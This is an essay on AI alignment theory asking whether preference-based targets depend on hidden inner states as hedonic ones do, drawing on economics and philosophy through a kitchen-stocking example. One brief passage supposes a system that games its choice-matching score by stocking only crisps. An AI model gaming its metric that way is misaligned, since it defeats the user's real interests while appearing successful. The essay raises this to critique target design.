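# Do preference-based alignment targets also depend on unobservable inner states?

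## The two targets and the claim that preferences are easier to specify

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human values or intentions. An alignment target is what the builders of an AI system mean it to promote or respect, stated precisely enough that someone could build or train a system to do it. "Human values" is too vague to count as a target. Two more definite candidates have long histories in moral philosophy and economics. A preference-based target is defined by what people want or would choose, while a hedonic target is defined by how pleasant or unpleasant experiences are.

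The two targets usually agree, because people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that his own selfish preferences match his hedonic interests about 90 percent of the time. The targets differ when, for example, a monk fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. An assistant aimed at the monk's preferences would help him fast, while one aimed only at how he feels during those two weeks might well bring him food.

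A hedonic target depends on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to have a toothache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Since valence in this sense belongs to conscious experience, whatever is unclear about consciousness is also unclear about a hedonic target. The main difficulty is the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical or functional processes come with experience at all. A functional description of a process covers what causes it and what it causes. A physiologist can trace how signals from a burned hand lead to a cry, a quick withdrawal and a lasting memory, and still be unable to explain why the burn hurts.

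Suppose an AI system stocks Ana's kitchen. Over 100 evenings with both crisps and fruit in reach, she took crisps on 80 and fruit on 20. Yet in her Sunday notes about what she wants in the house, she asks for crisps on only 20 evenings in 100. Her choices give the system a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chooses, while her notes give it a stated preference, which a person reports in words or on a form. The system would buy four times as many crisps if it followed her choices instead of her notes. Neither figure records how the snacks felt to eat. Ana may enjoy the crisps more every time, or she may reach for them out of habit and hardly taste them, and a system with a hedonic target would have to find out which.

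### The argument for preferences

The usual view is that builders are on firmer ground with Ana's preferences than with her feelings. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Builders can give an AI system only a target that they can state in observable terms.
2. Preferences show in behavior.
3. Feelings do not.
4. So a preference-based target is easier to specify than a hedonic one.

The conclusion is only about which target is easier to specify. Someone could accept it and still hold that feelings are what matters morally, and that this makes the engineers' task harder.

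The demand for observable terms is more reasonable if it lets a target contain hidden variables, meaning quantities that are not observed themselves, as long as the observations determine their values. Requiring every quantity to be observable would rule out most interesting targets and much of science. Nobody observes the mass of Jupiter, for example, but the orbits of its moons determine it, given the law of gravitation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data determine it uniquely, given the assumptions made. On this reading, the argument depends on how far behavior determines preferences and how far it determines feelings.

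The phrase "show in behavior" is ambiguous. If it means that behavior gives some evidence, then feelings show in behavior as well as preferences. How Ana spends her evenings is evidence about what she wants, and her face as she eats and her remark that the crisps were stale are evidence about how she feels. If it means that behavior leaves only one possible answer, the premise about preferences needs a defense, because Ana's record already supports two different shopping lists.

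There may be a sense in which behavior can show preferences but not feelings. *The talker–feeler gap*, an essay on whether anyone could know the valence of an AI system's states, distinguishes felt pleasure and suffering from preferences and reward signals. It attributes felt valence to other humans because they are made of the same stuff and came about through the same evolution and development. That inference rests on similarity, and behavior alone would not support it. A skeptic could accept everything Ana does in the kitchen and still ask whether she feels anything, though it would be silly to ask whether she really takes the crisps. But the premise was about what she wants, and taking the crisps is not the same as wanting them.

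### From felt utility to choice

Confidence in choices over feelings comes mainly from economics. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces the theory of consumer choice through three stages. The economists of the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, based their account of demand on the utilitarian notion of utility, a subjective quantity of pleasure and pain whose size was meaningful. In the 1930s and 1940s, their successors reduced utility to an ordering of options from better to worse. They dropped its tie to felt pleasure and stopped comparing one person's utility with another's. In 1938, Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory, an attempt to start from choices themselves. Each change was partly meant to bring the theory closer to something economists could observe.

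Lionel Robbins (1932) famously argued that neither observation nor introspection can compare different people's satisfactions. His opponents reasoned that the more income people have, the less they value an extra unit of it, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not suffer. Robbins objected that this conclusion requires such a comparison. If two observers disagree about whether a man, A, prefers n to m at certain prices, they can ask him or put him in the situation and watch. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, asking won't settle it, since each man may insist that he gets more, and a blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction.

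Robbins distinguished between one person's ordering and comparisons across people, not between observable preferences and unobservable feelings. He objected just as strongly to comparing preferences across people, and called the claim that A's preference stands above B's in importance "essentially normative". His distinction therefore gives no special support to a preference-based target that has to serve several people.

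Ana's case is also a problem for the other half of the contrast. Robbins held that either asking A or watching A would settle what A prefers, but asking Ana gives 20 evenings of crisps and watching her gives 80. A defender could fairly answer that Robbins meant a preference in fixed circumstances, and that a Sunday at the desk differs from a Tuesday night in front of the cupboard. Somebody would still have to decide which of the two preferences the kitchen should satisfy.

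Samuelson argued in *Economica* that the reformers had only partly removed utility from economics, and that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces" of it. Once economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, he argued, it could explain behavior only circularly. Yet the reformers had replaced it with claims about which bundles of goods a person is indifferent between, and many people would doubt that introspection reveals those either.

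The core of revealed preference theory is a consistency condition. In Hands's summary, a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. Read literally, Ana breaks this rule, because she has chosen each snack many times with both in reach. An economist can explain her choices by supposing that she is close to indifferent, that her tastes shift from one evening to the next, or that she picks partly at random. The tally of 80 and 20 fits all of these explanations, so inferring a preference from it requires some further assumption.

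The history is also less tidy than the three stages suggest. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) reviews Samuelson's early papers and finds that he advocated ordinal utility from around mid-1938, and that the common image of a young man bent on freeing economics from utility is therefore misleading. Hands finds that supporters of the successive theories never agreed on the empirical content of any of them.

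A passage that Hands quotes from a standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green (1995) is more awkward for the claim under test. The three economists describe two ways of modeling a person's decisions, one that starts from preferences and one that starts from choices. They say one advantage of the second is that choice behavior is directly observable, while preferences are not. On this view, preferences are unobservable, as pleasure is. People who call preferences observable are relying on a tradition whose own textbook says this only of choices, and whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices remains in dispute.

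Some economists had reservations about the change. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* compares the turn to orderings with behaviorism in psychology, which forbade the analysis of anything subjective, including thoughts. A ban that broad would rule out analyzing wants as well as pleasures. Ng (1997) calls the move to preference and choice an important methodological advance that economists then took too far. He recommends using the more objective concepts where they suffice and the subjective ones, including comparisons between people, where they are needed.

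### How the claim reached ethics and AI

Tomasik gives the most careful version in ethics of the claim that preferences are easier to specify. He observes that under a hedonic view, an evaluator has wide freedom in deciding how much happiness or suffering an experience contains. A utilitarian who gives more weight to suffering can score the same very painful episode as far worse than another utilitarian does. A preference view limits this freedom somewhat, because the scores should generally respect the person's observed preferences. When most people say that they are glad to be alive rather than temporarily unconscious, the evaluator should accept this and score their lives, at least at that moment, above zero.

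But Tomasik lets the evaluator depart from observed preferences in cases of irrationality, unfair discounting of the future, mistaken belief, or serious conflict between what the brain as a whole decides and how its hedonic parts react. He admits that deciding when these exceptions apply leaves plenty of room for judgment. Ana could fall under any of the four. Her choices therefore constrain the evaluator only after someone has decided that no exception applies, and the choices themselves don't show whether one does.

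The preference-based approach has become the default in AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues for replacing it, describes it as dominant in both the theory and practice of alignment. The paper traces the approach to the economic theory of revealed preference, which seemed to offer a way to infer what people prefer from what they choose, and even to quantify how strongly they prefer it. Machine learning researchers adopted the same idea when they began inferring reward functions from human behavior. A reward function describes what a person wants by assigning a number to each situation and action. The common method of training a model on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better also relies on this idea.

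The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known statement of this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell makes these principles precise with what he calls assistance games. In the simplest version, a human and a robot act together, and the robot has to maximize the human's payoffs, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what the human wants and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Ana's system might begin undecided between "she mostly wants crisps" and "she mostly wants fruit" and move toward crisps as it watches her over several evenings.

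How far the robot should update depends on what it assumes about how a person's wants lead to their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which studies these games, the robot has to infer the human's "type" from a dataset of preferences. A type covers both the person's taste and how limited their rationality is, but the robot is supposed to serve only the taste.

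Russell's third principle is about the source of information about preferences, which is different from the preferences themselves. Read this way, the principle does not support the idea that preferences can be observed directly. Russell also mentions extensions of the basic game for people who choose imperfectly and for people who do not know their own preferences. He lists how to compare preferences between people and what to do when a person's preferences change as open problems.

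### The hope that valence would be simpler

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion and expect a hedonic quantity to make alignment easier. Michael Johnson, who directs the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, has argued that if pleasure is a core part of what humanity values or should value, defining it exactly in terms of information theory could greatly simplify both the problem of what an advanced AI should maximize and the problem of how to load that value into it.

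Johnson thinks such a definition would also be useful if pleasure is only one value among many. Before letting an AI carry out a plan, its operators could check how the plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to pleasure, and treat a large drop as a warning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Reflective Processes* similarly proposes looking for "computer-legible targets" by mapping experiences to brain activity and to people's reports across many subjects and cultures.

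A research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied to Johnson in an online forum that an exact definition of pleasure would help little in either of two cases. If the builders give up on every value except pleasure, the fellow doubted that their job would get easier, and most people would not want the result. If they aim at more than pleasure, they need some method for capturing the rest of what people value, such as having the AI defer to human moral philosophers on some issues, and that method should capture pleasure too. The fellow was also skeptical of the warning signal, comparing it to asking an AI for the closing price of the Dow Jones, which is a rough check that things are going as expected but which someone could manipulate.

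Johnson replied that the goal was never a purely hedonic AI, and that the amount of horrific suffering in a possible future is a far better guide to its quality than a stock index. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the dilemma. Johnson made a better point with the example of cows. Some people think cows suffer more than humans because they have little intellect to dull their feelings, while others think they suffer less because they lack the kind of mind that language makes possible. Both views sound plausible and nobody has a good way to choose between them, so an AI that defers to human judgment takes on the same uncertainty.

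The dilemma also has a weakness, because it assumes that a method for capturing everything else people value exists or will exist. The usual candidates work from what people choose, say or would endorse on reflection, so the reply is only as strong as the claim that builders can specify a preference-based target from that kind of evidence.

### A yardstick for hidden variables

Both targets, then, seem to contain something hidden, though "hidden" can mean many things. For any hidden variable, it is useful to ask what it would take to determine its value.

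| What the observer has | What that includes | A question about Ana that it would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More choices | Further evenings of the same sort | Is 80 in 100 her usual rate, or did chance inflate it? |
| Her complete policy | What she would do in every possible situation | Would she take the fruit if it were already washed and cut? |
| Complete physical and functional knowledge | Every fact about her brain and body and what each process in them does | Did she notice the fruit before she reached for the crisps? |
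| None of these is enough | | Should the kitchen follow her evenings or her Sundays? |

A policy here is the full rule linking each situation to what a person would do in it. It covers far more than any record of behavior, since most situations never come up. It also includes what Ana would write on any form or say in answer to any question, so stated preferences count as behavior. The levels are cumulative, since her policy contains all the choices she will ever make, and someone with complete knowledge of her brain and body could work out her policy.

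A variable can end up in the bottom row for two reasons. There may be a fact about it that the physical and functional facts leave open, as some philosophers conclude about felt experience from the hard problem. Or the question may require a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a true want, which observation alone cannot supply. The question about evenings and Sundays looks like the second kind. Builders could get a fact of the first kind wrong and never find out, whereas a normative assumption is a judgment they can at least argue about openly.

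Nearly anything becomes identifiable by this yardstick if the observer assumes enough. If we assume that Ana usually picks what she wants most, we can infer from her 100 evenings that she wants crisps more often than fruit. If we instead assume that she usually picks what will feel best, we can infer from the same evenings that crisps usually feel better. Neither assumption comes from the data, so a fair comparison has to hold both targets' assumptions to the same standard.

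## Decide whether a preference is a choice or a state behind it

Builders who give Ana's kitchen system a preference-based target have to define "preference" before they can identify hers. Alignment researchers seldom define the term. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave "values" undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

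Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether a preference is a choice or a state behind it. Behaviorists hold that "Ana prefers crisps" only describes her choices, meaning that she takes the crisps, or would, when both snacks are in reach. Mentalists hold that it names a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes those choices. Behaviorism appeals to AI developers because it seems to make preferences fully observable, since anyone who has seen the pattern of choices would have seen the preference.

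### Preferences compared with electrons

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) is the most uncompromising recent defense of behaviorism. Dietrich and List (2016) reject behaviorism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, and break it down into three claims: economists should test their theories only against people's choices; two theories that imply the same choices have the same content; and a theory should represent choice behavior, ideally by describing people as if they were maximizing some quantity.

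Dietrich and List reply that the claim about content rests on a confusion between what a theory is about and the evidence for it. Archaeologists' evidence consists of old pots and other broken things, but their theories are about how people lived. Nobody sees an electron, only the trail of vapor it leaves in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. So even if choices were the only evidence economists had, it wouldn't follow that economics is only about choices.

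They argue that economics is a normal science, and that in any normal science, people provisionally treat what their best theories require as real, unless they have independent grounds for doubting those theories. The best theories of decision-making require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. They conclude that economists should treat these as real mental states, just as physicists treat electrons as real particles.

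Dietrich and List argue that preferences motivate actions, and that whatever plays this role in a person is, on the face of it, a mental state. They draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does. This is their answer to a behaviorist who grants that every economic model contains a ranking of options but insists that the ranking represents only the choices. The comparison with physics also assumes that the theory is a good one, and an economist has more reason to doubt this in Ana's case than a physicist has with electrons. Her choices break the consistency condition, so it is unclear whether she has a ranking of the two snacks in her head.

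The mentalism in this argument is modest in one respect, because Dietrich and List set aside what it is like to have a preference and consider only what preferences do. A hidden variable of that kind is no deeper than the third row of the yardstick, since complete physical and functional knowledge of Ana would show whether anything in her brain functions as a preference for crisps. They also describe a case in which the dispute would hardly matter in practice. If a person's choices involve no risk and meet all the standard consistency conditions, which real people's choices rarely do, exactly one ranking fits them, and whether that ranking also exists in the person's mind is mostly a question for metaphysics.

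### Why leave the mind out?

The best current case for behaviorism rests on the variety of ways people choose, not on the old distrust of unobservable things. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation, and that psychologists disagree about how all this works. A theory that describes only the resulting choices can cover all these cases. It can also cover rats and pigeons if they choose consistently.

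Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too specific to be ordinary states of mind. Someone might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. To describe her as consistent, the theorist has to give her a ranking of options like "coffee on an ordinary morning" and "tea before an important meeting", but she probably never formed one. Her simple attitudes, liking coffee and wanting to stay calm, explain what she did. On Thoma's view, an observer can infer them from the pattern of her choices.

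This is a good argument about how to use the word "preference" in economics, but it doesn't make it easier for a builder to find out what people want. Thoma doesn't deny that people have desires that explain their choices; she reserves "preference" for the pattern of choices and uses other words for what lies behind it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, similarly observes that an economist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine, meaning a state of mind, and still use the word at work for a pattern of choices. If the builders of Ana's system adopt the economists' usage, her preferences become observable, but it is still just as hard to find out whether she wants the crisps in the ordinary sense.

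Beck doubts that behaviorism has the advantages its defenders claim. A functionalist can also ignore the inner workings of a decision, since any mechanism that plays the right role counts as a preference. And a sentence can summarize someone's past choices accurately but be false as a description of the mechanism that produced them. Suppose an observer has seen the coffee drinker only on mornings without a meeting. "She ranks coffee above tea" accurately summarizes those mornings, but it is false as a description of whatever produces her choices, as her choice before an important meeting will show. Ana's system has the same problem if it has watched her only on evenings alone and now has to shop for guests.

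A behaviorist can answer that preferences include hypothetical choices, so the observer had too little data. That reply seems right to me, but it gives up some of behaviorism's original appeal, because only choices people have actually made can be observed. If Ana's preferences include what she would do, they depend on her complete policy, most of which no one will ever see.

Another objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if it is just that choice. "Ana took the crisps because she prefers them" would then mean only that she took them because she took them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a revealed preference explains many separate choices by uniting them under one description, so it need not be their cause. That kind of explanation may be enough to predict what Ana does in the evenings, but a builder who wants to know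 whether she takes the crisps out of habit needs to know the cause.

### A disposition, like being soluble

Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both readings. He argues against behaviorism with an example of two men who go to the same pizzeria. One likes it better than its rival, while the other likes the rival better but believes it is closed. They make the same choice from opposite preferences, so a preference cannot simply be a choice. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must use some facts about the mind to describe the options a person is choosing between, but maintains that the preference itself can still be behavioral.

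Yet Guala regards preferences as dispositions, not mental states. Solubility is a disposition in this sense, because salt dissolves in water whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. Similarly, a person with a preference will do a certain thing in certain circumstances, which include the person's beliefs. Different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. For example, Tony once fell ill after a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni three times, first from a gut reaction, then because he remembered the illness, and finally out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as expressions of the same preference.

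The mechanism behind a preference can be non-psychological. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one, and that is enough for them to have preferences in this sense. A hiring committee of three can prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith, even though no member ranks the candidates in a circle, because it votes on two candidates at a time and different members form the majority each time.

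I think this is the most accurate of the three accounts of how economists use the word. But it is an awkward basis for an alignment target, because the breadth that economists value leaves out a distinction a builder needs. Ana may take crisps because she likes them, or because her hand goes to that side of the cupboard. On this account, she has the same preference either way if both mechanisms would produce the same choices in the same circumstances. The committee also has preferences, but nothing goes well or badly for it as things do for Ana, so having a disposition cannot be enough to make satisfying it good for whoever has it.

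### A kitchen run on choices alone

None of these writers proposed revealed preferences as a goal for a machine. On normative questions, Gul and Pesendorfer accept only a minimal standard, which is whether a change could give someone an outcome they would choose over the present one without giving anyone else an outcome they would reject in favor of the present one. So a behaviorist target could fail in Ana's kitchen without undermining behaviorist economics.

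Mistakes are an obvious test of the view that preferences are choices. Beck takes from Thoma the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. A strict behaviorist has to say that Sam preferred the wasabi. Someone who accepts Thoma's concession about beliefs can say that Sam chose what looked like avocado and got something else. The concession doesn't help with Ana, who knows what crisps are. If she finishes the bag and says she wishes she hadn't, a behaviorist can record the remark and add that she asks for far fewer crisps on Sundays. This evidence shows a conflict within her behavior, but it doesn't show which part of the behavior is the mistake.

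A literal behaviorist target is also easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Suppose the system's score is the share of evenings on which Ana gets the snack she would choose from the shelf. The system can reach 100 percent by stocking only crisps. To block this, the builders have to count what she would choose from a wider range of snacks than the shelf holds, so the target again depends on choices she has never made.

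Economists have a standard method for predicting choices among options that nobody has faced. They fit a utility function, a formula that scores each option, to observed choices, then predict that people will pick whichever new option scores highest. Ana's system could estimate from her past choices how much she cares about salt, price and effort, and predict whether she would take olives. If the prediction is accurate, a behaviorist has no reason to object to it.

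Some preferences are about things a person never gets to choose. Ana can want her sister's operation to go well, though no decision of hers affects it. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, a reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, argues that even standard economics has content of this sort, which no general choice procedure could reveal. A behaviorist could still ask Ana what she hopes for, since answers count as behavior by the yardstick. But her answer would be a report about the operation, not a choice between its outcomes, so the behaviorist would be widening the definition of preference to include more than choices.

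### The residents' meeting

The behaviorist definition leaves open why satisfying a preference would be good for anyone. One evening a month, Ana goes to her building's residents' association meeting and brings biscuits, which the system orders. The meetings are dull. She would have a nicer time at home, and nobody would punish her for staying there. She goes because she agreed to serve on the committee and thinks people should keep their agreements. Going by her choices, she prefers the meeting to an evening at home.

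Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, summarize his argument as based on a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Ana would act from self-interest if she went to enjoy the company. She would act from sympathy if her neighbors' pleasure at seeing her made her happier too. Instead, she acts from commitment, which Sen defines as choosing something a person expects to leave them worse off than an available alternative.

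Sen observed that people call an option "preferred" both when somebody chooses it and when it makes that person better off. Much of what Ana buys fits both meanings, but she chose the meeting out of commitment, so her choice is no evidence that it was better for her. Sen concluded that a single ranking of options is too limited a description of a person, and proposed adding rankings of rankings. Ana might rank her evenings once by comfort and once by duty, and think it better to live by the duty ranking.

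The behaviorist's best reply is that the builders never promised to make Ana better off. An alignment target can be something to respect as well as something to promote, and a system that respects her choices will order the biscuits without considering whether the evening does her any good. I think this is right about the biscuits, since an assistant that kept her at home for her own comfort would be a bad one. But the reply works best when Ana has made a clear decision and needs help carrying it out. When the system shops ahead for evenings she hasn't made any decisions about, it has to choose which pattern in her behavior to follow, and the principle of respecting her choices doesn't determine which.

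A behaviorist can also try to detect commitment from behavior. Guala suggests that moral commitments mainly make behavior less sensitive to what a person stands to gain or lose, as when an honest official turns down a large bribe as readily as a small one. If Ana goes to the meeting whatever else is on that evening, the system could label the choice a duty and not treat it as evidence of what she enjoys.

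However, Guala gives a drug habit as another example of behavior that hardly changes when people must give up more for it, though he notes that even addicts usually respond a little. A duty and a craving could therefore lead to very similar choices. A builder will presumably want the system to help with the duty and be more careful about the craving. Further evidence might help distinguish them. For example, Ana would stand for the committee again when her term ends, while an addict might pay to be rid of the habit. But to use that evidence, builders have to assume that a choice about one's own motives outranks the choices those motives produce, and this normative assumption needs its own defense.

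Heathwood, a philosopher of well-being, starts from the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Ana's meeting is a problem for this theory because she wants to attend it, yet it seems to do nothing for her. Heathwood therefore separates two senses of wanting. In the merely behavioral sense, a person wants something if they are disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. In the other sense, they are genuinely attracted to it, and only wants of this kind bear on welfare. Ana wants to go to the meeting only in the behavioral sense, so getting there does not in itself benefit her.

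This threatens preference-based targets less than Sen's argument does, since it keeps the idea that welfare consists in getting what one wants. But it is just as damaging to behaviorism, because a builder who accepts it has to find out which of Ana's choices come from attraction. She is plainly disposed to take the crisps, but if she eats them out of habit and they don't appeal to her, 80 evenings of crisps may have done very little for her.

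Behaviorists can reasonably answer that attraction also shows in behavior. If Ana were drawn to the meetings, she would arrive early, stay to talk, and keep going after her term on the committee ended. In fact, without the promise she would stay at home. Her complete policy covers all these cases, so a system that had it could distinguish the meeting from an evening with friends without any theory of her inner life.

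How far a preference-based target depends on inner states depends on what attraction is. The test with the promise works because the builders already know to set promises aside. They would also need to know to set aside habit, fear of seeming rude, and anything else that can move a person toward something without making it appealing, and they can't get that list from Ana's choices. If attraction is also partly a feeling, so that the prospect of an evening with friends feels warm in a way that the prospect of the meeting doesn't, then two people could share a complete policy and still differ in what they are attracted to. A preference-based target would then depend on conscious experience, which was supposed to be what made a hedonic target harder. A functionalist can avoid this by defining attraction through its effects, such as what Ana notices and how much effort she will make. But anyone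 who accepts that definition of attraction has to consider accepting the same kind of definition for pleasure.

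## Work out what the person thought they were choosing

Ana chooses between the options as she sees them. If she believes the fruit has gone off, her taking the crisps is poor evidence of how much she likes fruit. To infer what she wants from her choice, a system needs information about how she would describe the options and how likely she thinks each outcome is, which a camera in the kitchen does not record.

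### The last apple in the basket

Sen gives an example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. She would take that apple if there were a second one in the basket. This violates the consistency condition of revealed preference theory, because adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. But to her, taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, and the inconsistency disappears once an observer describes them as different options.

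In another of Sen's examples, a woman would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but if he offers her tea or cocaine, she goes home. The longer menu has changed what she believes about him.

Redescribing the options can remove any inconsistency. Ana breaks the same condition by switching between snacks, but if the options are "crisps on 3 March" and "fruit on 3 March", she has never faced the same choice twice and can't have contradicted herself. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a character called Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after refusing the mountains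 is a different option from staying at home after refusing Rome. But if Maurice may draw any distinction he likes, the demand for consistency rules nothing out. Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

That rule is a normative assumption, and a kitchen system needs something like it. Suppose Ana eats more fruit when it is in the blue bowl. The builders could treat "fruit in the blue bowl" as a separate option and have the system buy a second blue bowl, or they could ignore the bowl as a distraction. Predictive accuracy can't settle whether the system should count the bowl among her wants, because tracking the bowl would improve forecasts of her choices whether she cares about it or it merely catches her eye.

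### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

Even when Ana and an observer agree on what her options are, she may be unsure what they will lead to. Decision theorists long hoped that a rich enough set of choices would reveal a person's beliefs as well as their preferences, even in cases like that of Guala's two men at the pizzeria. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms under which an observer can describe a person as maximizing expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Savage's theorem seemed to yield a single set of probabilities, which decision theorists took to be the person's beliefs.

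Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out why the choices don't determine the beliefs. Let P(s) be the probability Ana gives to a state of the world s, and U(a, s) the utility she gets from option a in that state. Her score for the option is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Now take any other probabilities P′(s), with neither P nor P′ zero in any state, and define new utilities U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · P(s)/P′(s). The new probabilities cancel:

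Σ P′(s) · U′(a, s) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s).

Every option keeps its score, so any choice that fits the original beliefs and utilities fits the new ones equally well, including choices Ana will never face. Even knowing what she would choose in every situation would therefore not separate what she believes from what she wants.

Suppose the fruit on Ana's counter may be ripe or spoilt, and she can't tell which without cutting it. Assume she always takes the option with the higher score, to set aside the further problem of mistakes in choosing. She takes the crisps. The system has a record of the supplier's deliveries, which shows that the true chance of ripe fruit is 70 percent. The table gives two readings of her choice.

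| | If she thinks ripe fruit has a 50% chance | If she thinks ripe fruit has an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth of ripe fruit | 10 | 6.25 |
| Worth of spoilt fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Worth of crisps when the fruit is ripe | 6 | 3.75 |
| Worth of crisps when the fruit is spoilt | 6 | 15 |
| Her score for fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Her score for crisps | 6 | 6 |
| Score for fruit at the true 70% | 7 | 4.375 |
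| Score for crisps at the true 70% | 6 | 7.125 |
| What the system should serve | Fruit | Crisps |

The ambiguity matters when the system knows more than Ana does and tries to use that knowledge to get her what she wants, which is much of the reason for having such a system. A system that only copied her would choose crisps on both readings. If she puts the chance of ripe fruit at p, ripe fruit is worth 5/p to her, while crisps are worth 3/p when the fruit is ripe and 3/(1 − p) when it is spoilt. The true chance is 70 percent, so the system should serve fruit if p is below about 0.61 and crisps if it is above.

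The 80 percent reading looks strange, because it makes crisps worth four times as much to her when the fruit next to them is bad. It is possible, though, since she might be relieved to have crisps when the fruit is bad and disappointed when it is good. Most observers would still assume that crisps are worth the same to her either way. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, and here it implies that p is 0.5, because only then does 3/p equal 3/(1 − p). But Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that the assumption is a tacit convention that the axioms don't imply. The probabilities an observer derives from choices by using it need not be the person's beliefs.

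Which things have a constant value can also be disputed. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated this with currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a sum of dollars if a certain event happens and winning the same sum if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will infer that she gives the event a probability of one half. Now suppose a euro will buy one dollar if the event happens and two if it doesn't. She will then value a euro bet against the event twice as highly as a euro bet on it. An observer who assumes that euros have the constant value will infer a probability of one third, even though her beliefs are the same.

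*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a case in which the usual convention is plainly false. Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She would like his expert opinion, so a decision theorist tries to infer it from how he bets. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then bet as if her chance of survival were two thirds. If her death would also make him more cautious about money, this could be detected, because his bets could imply different beliefs at different stakes, which violates one of Savage's axioms. But if her death only halves the value of money to him, his bets look perfectly consistent.

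### Ways to separate belief from desire

One way out uses people's influence over events, an idea that goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze. Suppose Ana thinks the fruit has a 50 percent chance of being ripe if she leaves it on the counter and an 80 percent chance if she puts it in the fridge, and she does whichever suits what she stands to gain. A rival reading has to multiply her probability of ripe fruit by some factor x and her probability of spoilt fruit by some factor y. If it uses the same factors in both situations, the new probabilities must add up to one each time:

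0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so only one reading fits. With the counter alone, there would be one equation and infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves the general version, which requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof also assumes that exerting the influence is no burden to the person, or is equally burdensome however they do it. Most ways of changing the odds take some effort, though Ana's walk to the fridge may take very little.

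The same algebra can work for people who have no influence over events but don't maximize expected utility. A wary person might hold a range of probabilities for ripe fruit, from 0.4 to 0.7, and judge each option by whichever probability makes it look worst. She would use 0.4 for a bet on ripe fruit and 0.7 for a bet on spoilt fruit, which again gives two equations. But the range inferred from her choices mixes what she believes with how much she dislikes uncertainty. Both methods also assume that the worth of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on which option led to it. Choices still don't identify the beliefs of someone who maximizes expected utility and has no influence over events. Baccelli calls the lack of a simpler answer an admission of failure for the revealed preference method.

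Other economists add preferences that nobody can observe in everyday choices. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) use what the person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and require those preferences to be consistent with the actual ones. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* objects that the inferred belief depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so this system doesn't guarantee a unique belief. It finds that a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does.

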